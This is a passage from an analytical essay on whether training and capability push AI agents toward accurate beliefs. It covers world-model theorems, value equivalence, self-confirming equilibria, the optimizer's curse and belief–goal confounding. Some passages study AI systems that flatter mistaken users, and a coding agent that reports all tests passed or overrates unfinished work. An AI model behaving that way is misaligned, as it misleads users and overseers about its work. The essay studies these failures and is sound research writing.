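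Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. An optimal agent that knows the flaky test will choose three passes in a row (a probability of 0.34) over one failure (0.30), but will choose one failure over four passes in a row (0.24). From those two choices alone, we can infer that the failure rate is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The extension to hidden states is odder because it applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the real states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After its opening choice, the agent can move at random until it has completed the trials, so it only has to be right about which alternative is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could succeed without encoding anything about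 the dynamics.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of goals, which is more realistic than assuming it does well on every one. The resulting guarantee is weaker. Under Theorem 1, the possible error shrinks toward zero as the goals get deeper, but under Nayebi's theorem an error slightly larger than the average failure rate remains possible however deep the goals are. An agent with an average failure rate of 0.05 could be right about 19 transitions in 20 and entirely wrong about the other one. An error confined to one subject, which is what critics of convergence expect, could therefore survive in an agent that is highly competent overall.

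Nayebi also proved a result about memory, which comes closer to the question of belief. Suppose the coding agent sees an empty command line, which looks the same whether its tests passed or failed an hour ago, and has to bet on whether the program will run. "Yes" wins 90% of the time if the tests passed, and "no" wins 90% of the time if they failed. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way and win half the time on average. An agent that wins close to 90% of the time must have kept some trace of the test result. But as Nayebi notes, no theorem can show that an agent must remember distinctions it never needs for its goals. If nothing the agent does later depends on the test result, it may forget it and still report that all tests passed.

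Nayebi shows that even perfect transition probabilities generally don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. So these proofs also don't imply that a competent agent would be right if it excused a failure by claiming that any other fix would have failed too.

### From encoded information to belief

An agent's policy is the full set of choices it would make, across every goal and every history. The theorems show that an observer who could query enough of the policy could work out how the environment behaves. A belief, by contrast, must be a state inside the system. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Zhu also notes that the term "world model" is loose enough to cover policies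 that contain one only implicitly.

The difference is clear in an agent that consists of a huge table listing the right move for every goal and history. An observer could recover the flaky test's failure rate from the table, but no entry represents that rate, and the agent never uses it. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a real system could store such a table only for shallow goals. A system with limited memory that succeeds at so many goals presumably computes its moves from something far more compact, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to have real beliefs, but it depends on limited memory and is not part of the proofs.

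The proofs also assume that someone tells the agent its goal, and sometimes which environment it is in. They recover the model by varying that input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that has to infer its situation from its own experience. Whatever it knows about its environment must then be in its memory, which is a more natural place to look for beliefs.

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of Theorem 1 that concerns the agent's beliefs more directly. Suppose the agent has its own model of the environment, which may be false, and makes choices that are nearly optimal according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same bound on the error. This suggests, though they don't spell it out, that if an agent acts on its model and also succeeds in the real environment, its model must be close to the truth, because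 the same estimates must be close to both the model and the truth. With *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the agent's model could be off by at most about 0.21 for an event of probability 0.5.

This is the strongest link between competence and true belief in these results. It assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, and it does not rule out several kinds of false belief.

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the current state correctly. It concerns how the environment changes, so it can't rule out the coding agent misreading the test output and sincerely reporting that every test passed. Nayebi's result about memory applies to that case only if later success depends on the test result.

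An agent might also use one set of internal states to choose its actions and another to describe them. Suppose it represents every failure rate as twice the real one, but also demands twice the usual probability before acting on it. Its choices would match those of an accurate agent, and an observer who studied them would recover the true rates. One could reply that an internal figure of 0.6 is really a belief of 0.3 if it guides action exactly as a belief of 0.3 would. That reply is less convincing if the agent reports the figure as 0.6. Conversely, Richens and colleagues note that an agent that plans badly may know more than its choices show, so studying its choices may not recover everything it knows.

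The theorems partly cover an agent's beliefs about its own abilities. The maintenance robot has to compare its chance of repairing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer. If it badly overrates its repairs, it will attempt the repair when it should fetch the engineer, and fall below the required 72%. But if the repair would work 75% of the time, the robot could choose it over the engineer and still meet the standard, so mild overconfidence can persist. Even gross overconfidence gets corrected only if the robot's goals make it choose between doing the work and handing it over. A coding agent that never faces that choice in training could overrate its own work without failing at any of its training goals.

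## The view that accuracy extends only as far as feedback does

A more modest position lies between the claims that training makes beliefs accurate and that it distorts them. This view holds that training corrects a belief when the belief affects something that training measures, and otherwise leaves it as it happened to form. For example, a coding agent that misjudges which functions are slow will write slow programs, and developers who reward speed will correct the error. But if the agent has a false idea of why an old programming language fell out of use, no reward depends on it, so the idea it got from the training text or by chance remains. Greater capability doesn't correct such errors, because a more capable learner only gets better at what training measures.

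### Models that are equally good for planning

An agent that plans with a world model uses it to estimate how much reward each action will bring. It needs a value function *v*, which gives every state a number for the reward to expect from there on. Under a policy π, the agent computes the value of a state *s* from the values of the states that may follow it:

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*|*s*) [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) ]

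Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *p* is the model's probability for each next state. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if this calculation gives the same results with both for a given set of policies and value functions.

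A model can predict rewards correctly and still misdescribe the world. Suppose a coding agent is about to release a new version of a website. The reward is 10 for a healthy site, 5 for a slow one and 0 for a crashed one. The release always makes the site slow, but the agent's model gives a 50% chance of a healthy site and a 50% chance of a crash. The expected reward is 5 either way, so the agent decides correctly whether to go ahead. Training that only compares expected rewards with actual ones would not correct the model. Training that made the agent predict the state of the site would expose the error after one release.

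A second task can also expose the model's error. Suppose another client considers a slow site as bad as a crashed one. The release is then worth 0 to that client, but the agent's model still values it at 5. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding independent policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true model is left. Defenders of convergence can accept this. They disagree with proponents of the feedback view about whether real training is varied enough to rule out the false models that matter.

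Grimm and colleagues also give a reason a developer might prefer a less accurate model. They proved that when a system has too little capacity to represent everything, the model that best predicts the environment may plan imperfectly even when another model within that capacity would plan perfectly. In small navigation, ball-catching and pole-balancing tasks, models trained to be value equivalent led to better decisions than models trained to predict what happens next, especially when capacity was tight. Competition between systems could therefore favour the less accurate one.

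Many of these inaccuracies are omissions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being able to ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task, and an agent that has no view about something doesn't have a false belief about it. But value equivalence also permits false beliefs, such as expecting crashes that never happen.

### Errors that an agent's own choices protect

An error can also survive when it causes the agent large losses. For example, an agent might play a slot machine with two arms, where arm A pays one coin on 50% of pulls and arm B pays one coin on 70%. The agent knows A's rate but thinks B pays on only 30% of pulls, so it always pulls A. It earns an average of 0.2 coins less per pull than it would from B, but it never sees evidence of its error because A pays as often as it expects. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Yudkowsky's argument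 that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions doesn't apply here, because the agent never tests its wrong prediction.

The obvious remedy is to try arm B, but that information isn't free, so Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that it is worth having. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that B pays 70% of the time and an 80% chance that it pays 20% of the time, which averages to 30%. Twenty pulls of B would show almost conclusively which rate is right, at an expected cost of 20 × 0.2 = 4 coins. If B is better, the agent gains 0.2 coins on each later pull, so the expected gain from the trial is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 coins per later pull. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 100 pulls remain, and an agent that is already certain that B is worse will never try it.

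Developers often make systems try actions at random during training, which removes many errors of this kind. The problem is worse when a system learns from records of past decisions. A shop that has never discounted coffee has no data on what a discount would do. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) found that several training choices did not make a retail model right about promotion plans outside the shop's history. Building in knowledge of how sales respond to price did help.

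In the slot machine example, the agent could have learned the truth from a few pulls. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, also cover agents that never consider the true explanation. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief fits the evidence at least as well as any other it considers possible. For a single agent, the misfit of a belief *θ* is

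*K*(*σ*, *θ*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *σ*(*x*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *Q*(*y*|*x*) ln[ *Q*(*y*|*x*) / *Q*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*|*x*) ],

where *σ*(*x*) is how often the agent takes action *x*, *Q* gives the true probability of each outcome *y*, and *Q*<sub>*θ*</sub> gives the probability the agent believes in. Each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it. An agent that never pulls arm B has *σ*(B) = 0, so a belief of 30% fits its evidence exactly as well as the true 70%.

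One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Suppose a student's performances vary at random and the instructor's comments have no effect. Below-average performances are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the performances that follow them are, on average, at the mean. The instructor therefore sees an average improvement of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and an equal decline after praise. She never considers that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. She starts to criticise some good performances too, and more data only confirms her view.

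Esponda and Pouzo note that if the instructor considered more explanations, including the possibility that a good performance doesn't carry over to the next one, she would learn that her comments make no difference. This supports the convergence side, since a more capable system can presumably consider more explanations. But another of their examples shows why it may have no incentive to. A taxpayer wrongly believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate, when the rate rises with income. In one version, her estimate of that rate equals the true average rate on an extra dollar at the amount of work she chooses. She therefore works exactly as much as a fully informed person would, and correcting her belief would earn her nothing.

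*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that flatter their users. Suppose raters approve 60% of the time when a system agrees with a mistaken user and 80% when it corrects the user, but the system assumes that these two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and continues to agree. If it always corrects users, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and continues to correct them. With these numbers, a system that agrees more than 75% of the time ends up always agreeing, although correcting users would get more approval.

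This trap arises only if the system can't estimate the two rates separately. Otherwise, it would discover the advantage of honesty after trying both options enough times. Xu, Qu and colleagues tested six language models by putting the results of their earlier choices in the prompt. When raters approved of both options more than half the time, some runs settled on agreement and others on honesty, as the theory predicts. When both rates were low, the models kept switching. But simply repeating whatever just worked and abandoning whatever just failed would produce a similar pattern, so the results don't show that the models had the false belief. The models also received no further training, so the results don't show what training would do.

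### Questions that training can't score

For some questions, no choice the agent makes will bring useful evidence. *Inaccessible Information* (2020), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses a related problem. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say. They can check those predictions, but not its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" The model may well have accurate beliefs about her thoughts, since these affect what she says next, but it gets no feedback on whether it reports those beliefs accurately.

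Other questions give no feedback on the belief either. Questions about the far future are the clearest case, because the answer comes too late to train the system that made the forecast. Developers can use substitutes, such as training a system on old records and asking it about events that have since happened. This works for questions with precedents, such as how often dams fail within 50 years, but much less well for events unlike anything in the records.

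Counterfactual questions about particular cases can remain open however much data there is. Suppose a very large trial finds that 60% of treated patients recover, compared with 40% of untreated patients. The treatment may have saved 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 60% and harmed the other 40%, who would have recovered without it. Either way, the trial results would be the same, because no patient is both treated and untreated. A system could firmly believe either hypothesis and never make a failed prediction about a trial of this kind. If its score counted only recoveries, it could also recommend the treatment with equal success under either belief.

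In philosophy, there may be no later observation that settles a question. If a system concludes that a large population with modest lives is better than a small one with excellent lives, training can compare that answer with what people write or what raters prefer, but not with the outcome of an experiment. The feedback view predicts that the system's answer will follow those opinions. The opinions may be right, but the pressure to match them would be just as strong if they were wrong.

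### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a system that predicts well also learns the structure behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions. They then trained it further on a small sample of forces to see whether it would apply Newton's law of gravity to the rest. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* the distance between them.

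The transformer's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a formula-searching program to find the law that the predictions followed, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

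The results for the board game Othello fit the feedback view even more closely. Models trained on lists of moves learned to choose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then trained one to reconstruct the board. It got some of the pieces wrong, but its incorrect board often allowed the same moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information about the board to choose legal moves, which was its original task.

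The test measures how a model extends a small amount of new training, but a model might represent gravity somewhere without using it for that. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the networks and traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their transformer began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned a map of space accurate enough to work out distances.

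Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. A transformer given 100 past positions almost perfectly represented the shape of each planet's orbit, the ellipse Johannes Kepler described, but represented the force less precisely. When given only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's position and velocity, which is all one needs to apply Newton's law.

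This partly answers Vafa and colleagues, since an ordinary network represented gravitational force without anyone building the law into it. But Liu and colleagues got this result by limiting how much of the orbit's history the transformer saw. The transformer that saw a longer history predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who selected for accurate predictions would have chosen that one.

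Kepler's ellipses, however, are exactly right for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, the only situation in the data, so they aren't a false belief. They would fail if another star passed close by, and Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model based on forces would handle such unfamiliar cases. Both kinds of model score well on the training data, so which one a network learns depends on things like input format and how much past data it receives.

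### Whether accuracy carries over to untested questions

Defenders of convergence answer that general reasoning skill carries over to questions that nobody checks. The best experimental support comes from Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026). *Inverting the Bellman Equation* studies agents that learn to estimate the future reward of each action without being trained to predict anything else, and works out which model of the environment would make those estimates consistent. If the estimates are exact and cover enough varied goals, only the true model fits them. In practice, a few goals were often enough. In a small four-room world, one goal was enough when moves had predictable effects, four when a random wind blew, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

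The researchers also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions. The world model they recovered from the agent was also accurate about the arm's speed, which never affected the reward directly. New controllers trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen speeds. Speed affects where the arm goes next, so an agent that was wrong about speed would also misjudge positions. Feedback can therefore correct beliefs about anything that influences a measured result, which includes far more than the results themselves. It can't correct beliefs about facts that have no such influence.

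Other experiments found less carry-over. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined agents with a component that predicts how their internal summary of a scene will change. For an agent that had to swing up and balance a pole, predictions ten steps ahead scored 97% on a measure of agreement with what it later computed from observation when it received exact positions and speeds, but only 30% when it received images alone. It still solved the task from images because parts of the agent trained on reward made up for the bad predictions. In two of three tasks, image-based agents of this type did much worse when they had to plan with the predictive component alone. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples rather than a general rule.

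The two studies are compatible. Letcher and colleagues found that the accuracy of the model implied by an agent's reward estimates rose almost in step with its performance. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined a separate component and found no correlation between its accuracy and the agent's reward across 30 tasks. An agent can apparently hold accurate information in the parts that determine its score while making inaccurate predictions elsewhere. This matters for honesty if a system's reports draw on the less accurate parts.

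Language models provide similar evidence. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared agents trained to predict the real result of each action with agents trained on mismatched results. Across three settings, the mismatched training reduced prediction accuracy by 15% to 62%, but lowered the success rate on first attempts by less than three percentage points. Rewarding success would therefore put little pressure on such an agent to correct its predictions.

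None of these experiments tests the general reasoning that defenders of convergence have in mind. A language model weighs arguments, unlike an agent that balances a pole. But good reasoning also needs evidence, and on some questions there is very little. A skilled reasoner should be uncertain about those questions, so the defensible claim is that a capable system will be well calibrated on them, even if it can't be accurate.

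Feedback on some questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on others. Two systems could be equally well calibrated on questions that get settled within a year but differ on questions about the year 2100. One might reason with the same care, while the other repeats popular opinion with 95% confidence. Scoring only the short-term questions doesn't distinguish between them. Simplicity favours the careful system, because it uses one method for everything. But popular opinion is already in the training text, so a system doesn't need to learn anything extra to repeat it.

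In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The feedback view predicts such a gap. If skill carried over fully, progress in mathematics and programming should have brought similar progress in areas where no program can check the answer. The gap doesn't refute a weaker version of the convergence view, in which skill carries over slowly or in part. Open-ended tasks also require things like taste and knowledge of what a client wants, so a system could do badly at them without believing anything false.

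The feedback view also predicts that where nothing tests a belief, mistakes will follow the training text or accidents of the system's design. It gives no reason to expect mistakes that favour the system or its goals, unless the training text already favours them. If systems consistently erred in their own favour, something other than a lack of feedback would have to explain it.

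## The view that goals distort beliefs when both are learned together

Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true. A trained agent can make the same kind of error even if no developer intended it and the error doesn't help the agent persuade anyone. Training usually scores an agent's actions, which depend on both its beliefs and its goals. Training can therefore change a belief in a way that improves the score, whether or not the new belief is more accurate.

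### Probability and stakes

Suppose the coding agent has written a bug fix with a 0.2 chance of corrupting data, which would be a loss of 10. It can run a slow check that would catch the problem. Skipping the check has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should run it whenever the loss from the delay is less than 2. A mistaken agent thinks the chance is 0.4 and the loss from corrupted data is only 5. It also gets 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it makes the same decision however long the check takes. Its false belief and its wrong value cancel out, so rewarding good decisions about the check will correct neither.

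Economists call this the identification problem. As Tsakas (2023) explains, a person's choices reveal her beliefs only if we assume that the value she places on an outcome doesn't depend on which state the world is in. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that for any probability between 0 and 1, some set of values would lead to exactly the same choices. To construct it, one keeps the product of probability and utility constant for every act *a* in every state *s*:

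P̃(*s*) *ũ*(*a*, *s*) = P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

New evidence can make the two agents in the example act differently. Suppose a warning appears that is three times as likely if the fix corrupts data as if it doesn't. The accurate agent raises its probability of corruption from 0.2 to 0.43 and its expected loss to 4.3. The mistaken agent raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.67 but expects to lose only 3.3. If running the check means a loss of 4, only the accurate agent runs it. The mistaken agent could still match the accurate one in every case, but only if it cared half as much about the loss from the check when the fix corrupts data, and a third more when it doesn't. An agent is unlikely to learn values that odd, so the problem mostly affects agents that train on a narrow range of decisions.

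When the product of probability and value is wrong, training may change the wrong factor. Suppose an agent has learned the right probability, 0.2, but values the damage at 5 instead of 10. Its expected damage is then 1 when it should be 2. If each training step reduces the squared error in this product, it changes each factor in proportion to the size of the other, so at first the probability moves 25 times as fast as the value. By the time the product reaches 2, the probability is about 0.40 and the value has barely moved from 5, so training has fixed the agent's decisions by making its accurate belief false. The result depends on the units, since an agent that measured damage in thousands would have corrected its value instead. But developers don't choose the units that a neural network uses internally.

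Beliefs can also become part of goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but believe they are healthy. Common methods of learning a reward function from people's choices don't distinguish these two reasons. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge each step by where it will lead, such a method can learn a reward function that treats a state's future benefits as benefits of the state itself. Alice's belief about health then becomes part of the assistant's goal, and the assistant could keep serving vegetables even after learning that the belief is false.

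This can do harm even when the belief is true. In the main example, an agent waits in a state that it rarely manages to leave, passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and reaches a valuable goal, after which it must wait again. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step and the goal gives a reward of 100, repeating this cycle earns an average of 0.97 per step. But if the learned reward function gives 5 for preparation, the agent can earn 5 per step by preparing forever, compared with about 1.03 for repeating the cycle. By the standards of the person it serves, it then earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The agent's beliefs may all be accurate and only its goal wrong, though an onlooker might think it overestimates how much further preparation will help.

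### Learning from successes

The errors described so far could make an agent too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic, but learning from successes pushes its beliefs toward optimism.

One family of methods treats choosing an action as a prediction problem: given that an agent succeeded, what did it probably do? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that assuming success also changes the probabilities of what happens next. By Bayes' rule, the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a* becomes

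P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, success) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(success | *s*′) / P(success | *s*, *a*).

The denominator is the same for every next state, so the new probability of a state is proportional to its old probability times the chance of success from that state. Suppose a gamble wins with probability 0.1, and the chance of success is 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. The products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for a win and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a loss, so the probability of a win given success is 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36. This is the correct proportion of successful agents that won the gamble, but an agent that uses it as the chance of winning next time has a false belief, because that chance is still 0.1.

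The framework that Levine reviews represents reward as a chance of success, giving an outcome with reward *r* a weight of *e*<sup>*r*</sup>. The win is then worth 0 and the loss −1.61, so the gamble is worth −1.45 on average. An agent that assumes it will succeed values the gamble at ln 0.28 = −1.27, so it prefers the gamble to a certain −1.35. Levine explains that the agent reasons as if it had some control over its luck. His correction keeps the probabilities of the next states at their true values and infers only the actions. The agent then values the gamble at −1.45 and turns it down. The correction is unnecessary if each action can have only one result, because the agent then has no luck to misjudge.

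Return-conditioned sequence models have the same fault. Developers train them on records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward that followed, then ask for a high reward and carry out the predicted actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the records. The first is safe and always earns 1. The second is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third never earns exactly 1. Two thirds of the records that earned 1 therefore contain the safe action, and one third contain the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 picks the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

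Paster and colleagues proved that such a model reliably achieves the outcome it is asked for only if that outcome carries no information about how chance events turned out. They therefore sort the records into groups that reveal nothing about luck and ask for a group's average reward instead of a single record's. This raised the best average score, out of a maximum of 1, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns that information about luck can also reach the model through a learned summary of future events.

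Developers of language models use a related method. They sample many answers, keep the successful ones, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact imitation never makes a model less successful, provided that "success" matches what developers want. This is compatible with the gambling example, because choosing among the three actions at random would have averaged less than −0.5. The improvement can be small. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, a round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better one. But if developers count only exceptionally high scores as successes, they can favour options that usually score poorly and occasionally score very high.

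Russo notes that imitating successful actions can't recreate the luck that accompanied them. Luck plays no part in writing text, where the next word is the one the model picked, but it can affect an agent that uses tools. Suppose the coding agent's first fix works 30% of the time. The agent always completes the task when that fix works, and completes it 25% of the time when it doesn't. The first fix will then have worked in 63% of the successful transcripts. By Russo's theorem, imitating the agent's actions in those transcripts would be safe, but a model that also learned to predict their test results would predict that its first fix works about twice as often as it does. The theorem doesn't rule out this error because it concerns how often the model succeeds, not how often it predicts success.

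### The optimizer's curse

An agent can also become too optimistic just by comparing its options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If there are ten options, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is unbiased with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. The decision-maker is therefore disappointed by 1.54 on average. With three options, the average is 0.85.

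Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of different values. Let *i* be the option that looks best and *j* the one that is really best, with estimates *V* and true values *v*. Then *V*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>*j*</sub>, because *i* looks best, and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *v*<sub>*j*</sub>, because *j* is best. It follows that

*V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *v*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>*j*</sub> − *v*<sub>*j*</sub>.

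The right-hand side averages zero because the noise doesn't affect which option is really best. The average disappointment on the left therefore can't be negative.

The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. If three options are worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 when Δ is 1 and to 0.07 when Δ is 3. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) of their original simulation, in which an error had made the curse look much weaker than it is. Errors that affect every estimate equally also do less harm, because they don't change which option looks best.

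The same arithmetic applies when a language model writes several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. According to a formula in Arbuzov (2026), *Decision System Engineering*, if half of the variation in scores reflects real quality, the top score among ten answers overstates that answer's quality by about 1.09 standard deviations of the scoring error.

A more capable agent makes smaller errors, but it can also consider more options, so it doesn't necessarily overrate its choice by less. If it halves its errors but compares 1,000 equally good options instead of ten, it overrates its choice by 1.62 instead of 1.54. Asking for more opinions also has limits. Arbuzov calculates that when the biases of 12 judges correlate at 0.9, averaging their scores removes about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges would. An agent that asked copies of itself to check a plan could therefore gain confidence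 while keeping nearly all of its bias.

### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose the coding agent screens programs for security holes. Missing a hole costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. If *p* is the probability of a hole, raising the alarm is worthwhile when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 0.1. An agent with accurate beliefs can apply that threshold. A biased agent can get the same results by raising the alarm whenever it thinks a hole is more likely than not, as long as it inflates each probability to

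*q* = 9*p* / (9*p* + 1 − *p*).

This turns 0.1 into exactly 0.5, so both agents raise the alarm in the same cases. But when the true probability is 0.3, the biased agent believes it is 0.79 and may well report that figure to a user.

Rewarding only the right alarms favours neither agent. Developers can also create the bias directly by training a model to predict holes and weighting its penalty nine times as heavily when there is a hole. The formula for *q* then gives the prediction with the lowest average penalty.

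The bias causes mistakes once the agent has a client who minds false alarms as much as missed holes. The right threshold for that client is 0.5. The accurate agent only has to adopt the new threshold, but the biased agent will keep raising unnecessary alarms unless its beliefs change.

When mistakes have unequal consequences, an agent can become too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. If the coding agent gains from each task it completes and loses nothing when it fails, it should attempt every task. It might do this because it believes it will probably succeed, or because it follows a rule to always try. Agents do often overestimate their chances of success, but unequal consequences are only one possible cause.

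*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning to behave in a certain way came to rationalise that behaviour when later instructions conflicted with it. These rationalisations are statements the models made, so they don't prove that the models' beliefs had changed.

### Keeping beliefs and goals apart

Defenders of convergence can reply that designers know how to remove these biases. One remedy is to train beliefs separately, by scoring an agent's predictions on everything that happened, including failures, regardless of what the agent wants. Language model pretraining resembles this, since it doesn't reward hopeful predictions. The agent can then combine accurate probabilities with whatever values and thresholds its task requires.

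The remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents this as a simple use of Bayes' rule. If the true values of options vary around a mean *m* with variance *τ*², and an estimate *V* has error variance *σ*², the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

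If *m* = 0 and *τ* = 1, a familiar plan with an estimate of 2 and an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 1.0, while a speculative plan with an estimate of 3 and an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6. The agent should choose the familiar plan, even though the speculative one had the higher estimate. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know what to expect beforehand.

When every option has the same prior and equally large errors, shrinkage lowers the estimates without changing their order. The agent makes the same choice with or without it, so rewarding good choices creates no pressure to correct the estimates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding the best option from estimating its value, and shows that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants.

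Even designers who keep prediction and choice apart can miss the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers that reported benefits from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate the results of decisions that nobody had made. To test this approach, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities under conditions where no method could beat random assignment. The standard approach still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

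The predictive model in such a study can be accurate and well calibrated on past decisions. But statistical methods typically pull estimates toward zero where data is scarce, and an optimizer can exploit the resulting errors by choosing unusual decisions. Using one model to choose decisions and another, trained on separate data, to evaluate them doesn't help if both share this bias. Bastani and colleagues recommend using real outcomes from cases where a randomised past decision matched the proposed one. After they shared their criticism, the researchers behind one refugee matching method used this kind of evidence to show that their method did improve employment.

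These remedies are easiest to apply when a system has separate parts, such as a program that predicts a patient's risk and a rule for deciding whom to treat. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts at once, based on the final reward. Developers have reasons to prefer end-to-end training, since Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for planning can lead to better decisions than models trained for accuracy. Many language model agents combine the two approaches, with reinforcement learning changing some or all of the parameters that pretraining set. Nothing guarantees that these changes will affect only the agent's goals and not its beliefs.

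Defenders have a better reply for agents that train on varied tasks. One accurate probability can serve many decisions with different stakes, whereas a biased agent would need a different bias for each. An agent that makes forecasts and learns from their errors could also discover that its chosen plans fall short of its forecasts by an average of 1.54, and allow for it. But these pressures depend on the stakes varying or on training that scores the forecasts themselves. The mathematics also doesn't show how large the biases are in current language models. That would require measuring a model's beliefs before and after reinforcement learning, on questions where an error would increase its reward.

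The coding agent's estimate of whether its work is finished could plausibly have such a bias. The agent uses this estimate mainly to decide whether to stop, and the penalties for stopping too early or too late may hardly vary during training. If training penalizes early stopping only lightly, an agent that too readily believes its work is finished could score just as well as one that judges its work accurately and knowingly submits it unfinished.

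## When false belief or ignorance pays in dealings with others

Rivals, customers and insurers respond to what an agent knows or believes, whereas a flaky test fails 30% of the time whether or not the agent knows its failure rate. Good's theorem about free information assumes that nobody responds to the agent's knowledge or beliefs. When others do respond, an agent can lose by learning something or gain by believing something false.

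### How a forecast can destroy insurance

Suppose a storm is about to damage one of two neighbouring farms and is equally likely to hit either. The undamaged farm will earn 100 and the damaged one 36. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his income, so both dislike risk. If they agree to share their income, each gets 68 for certain, which has a utility of 8.25. If they don't, each has an expected utility of (10 + 6)/2 = 8.

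If a perfect forecast identifies the farm before the farmers agree to share, the lucky farmer has no reason to do so. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is then only 8, the same as from a guaranteed income of 64, so each would pay up to 4 to stop the forecast.

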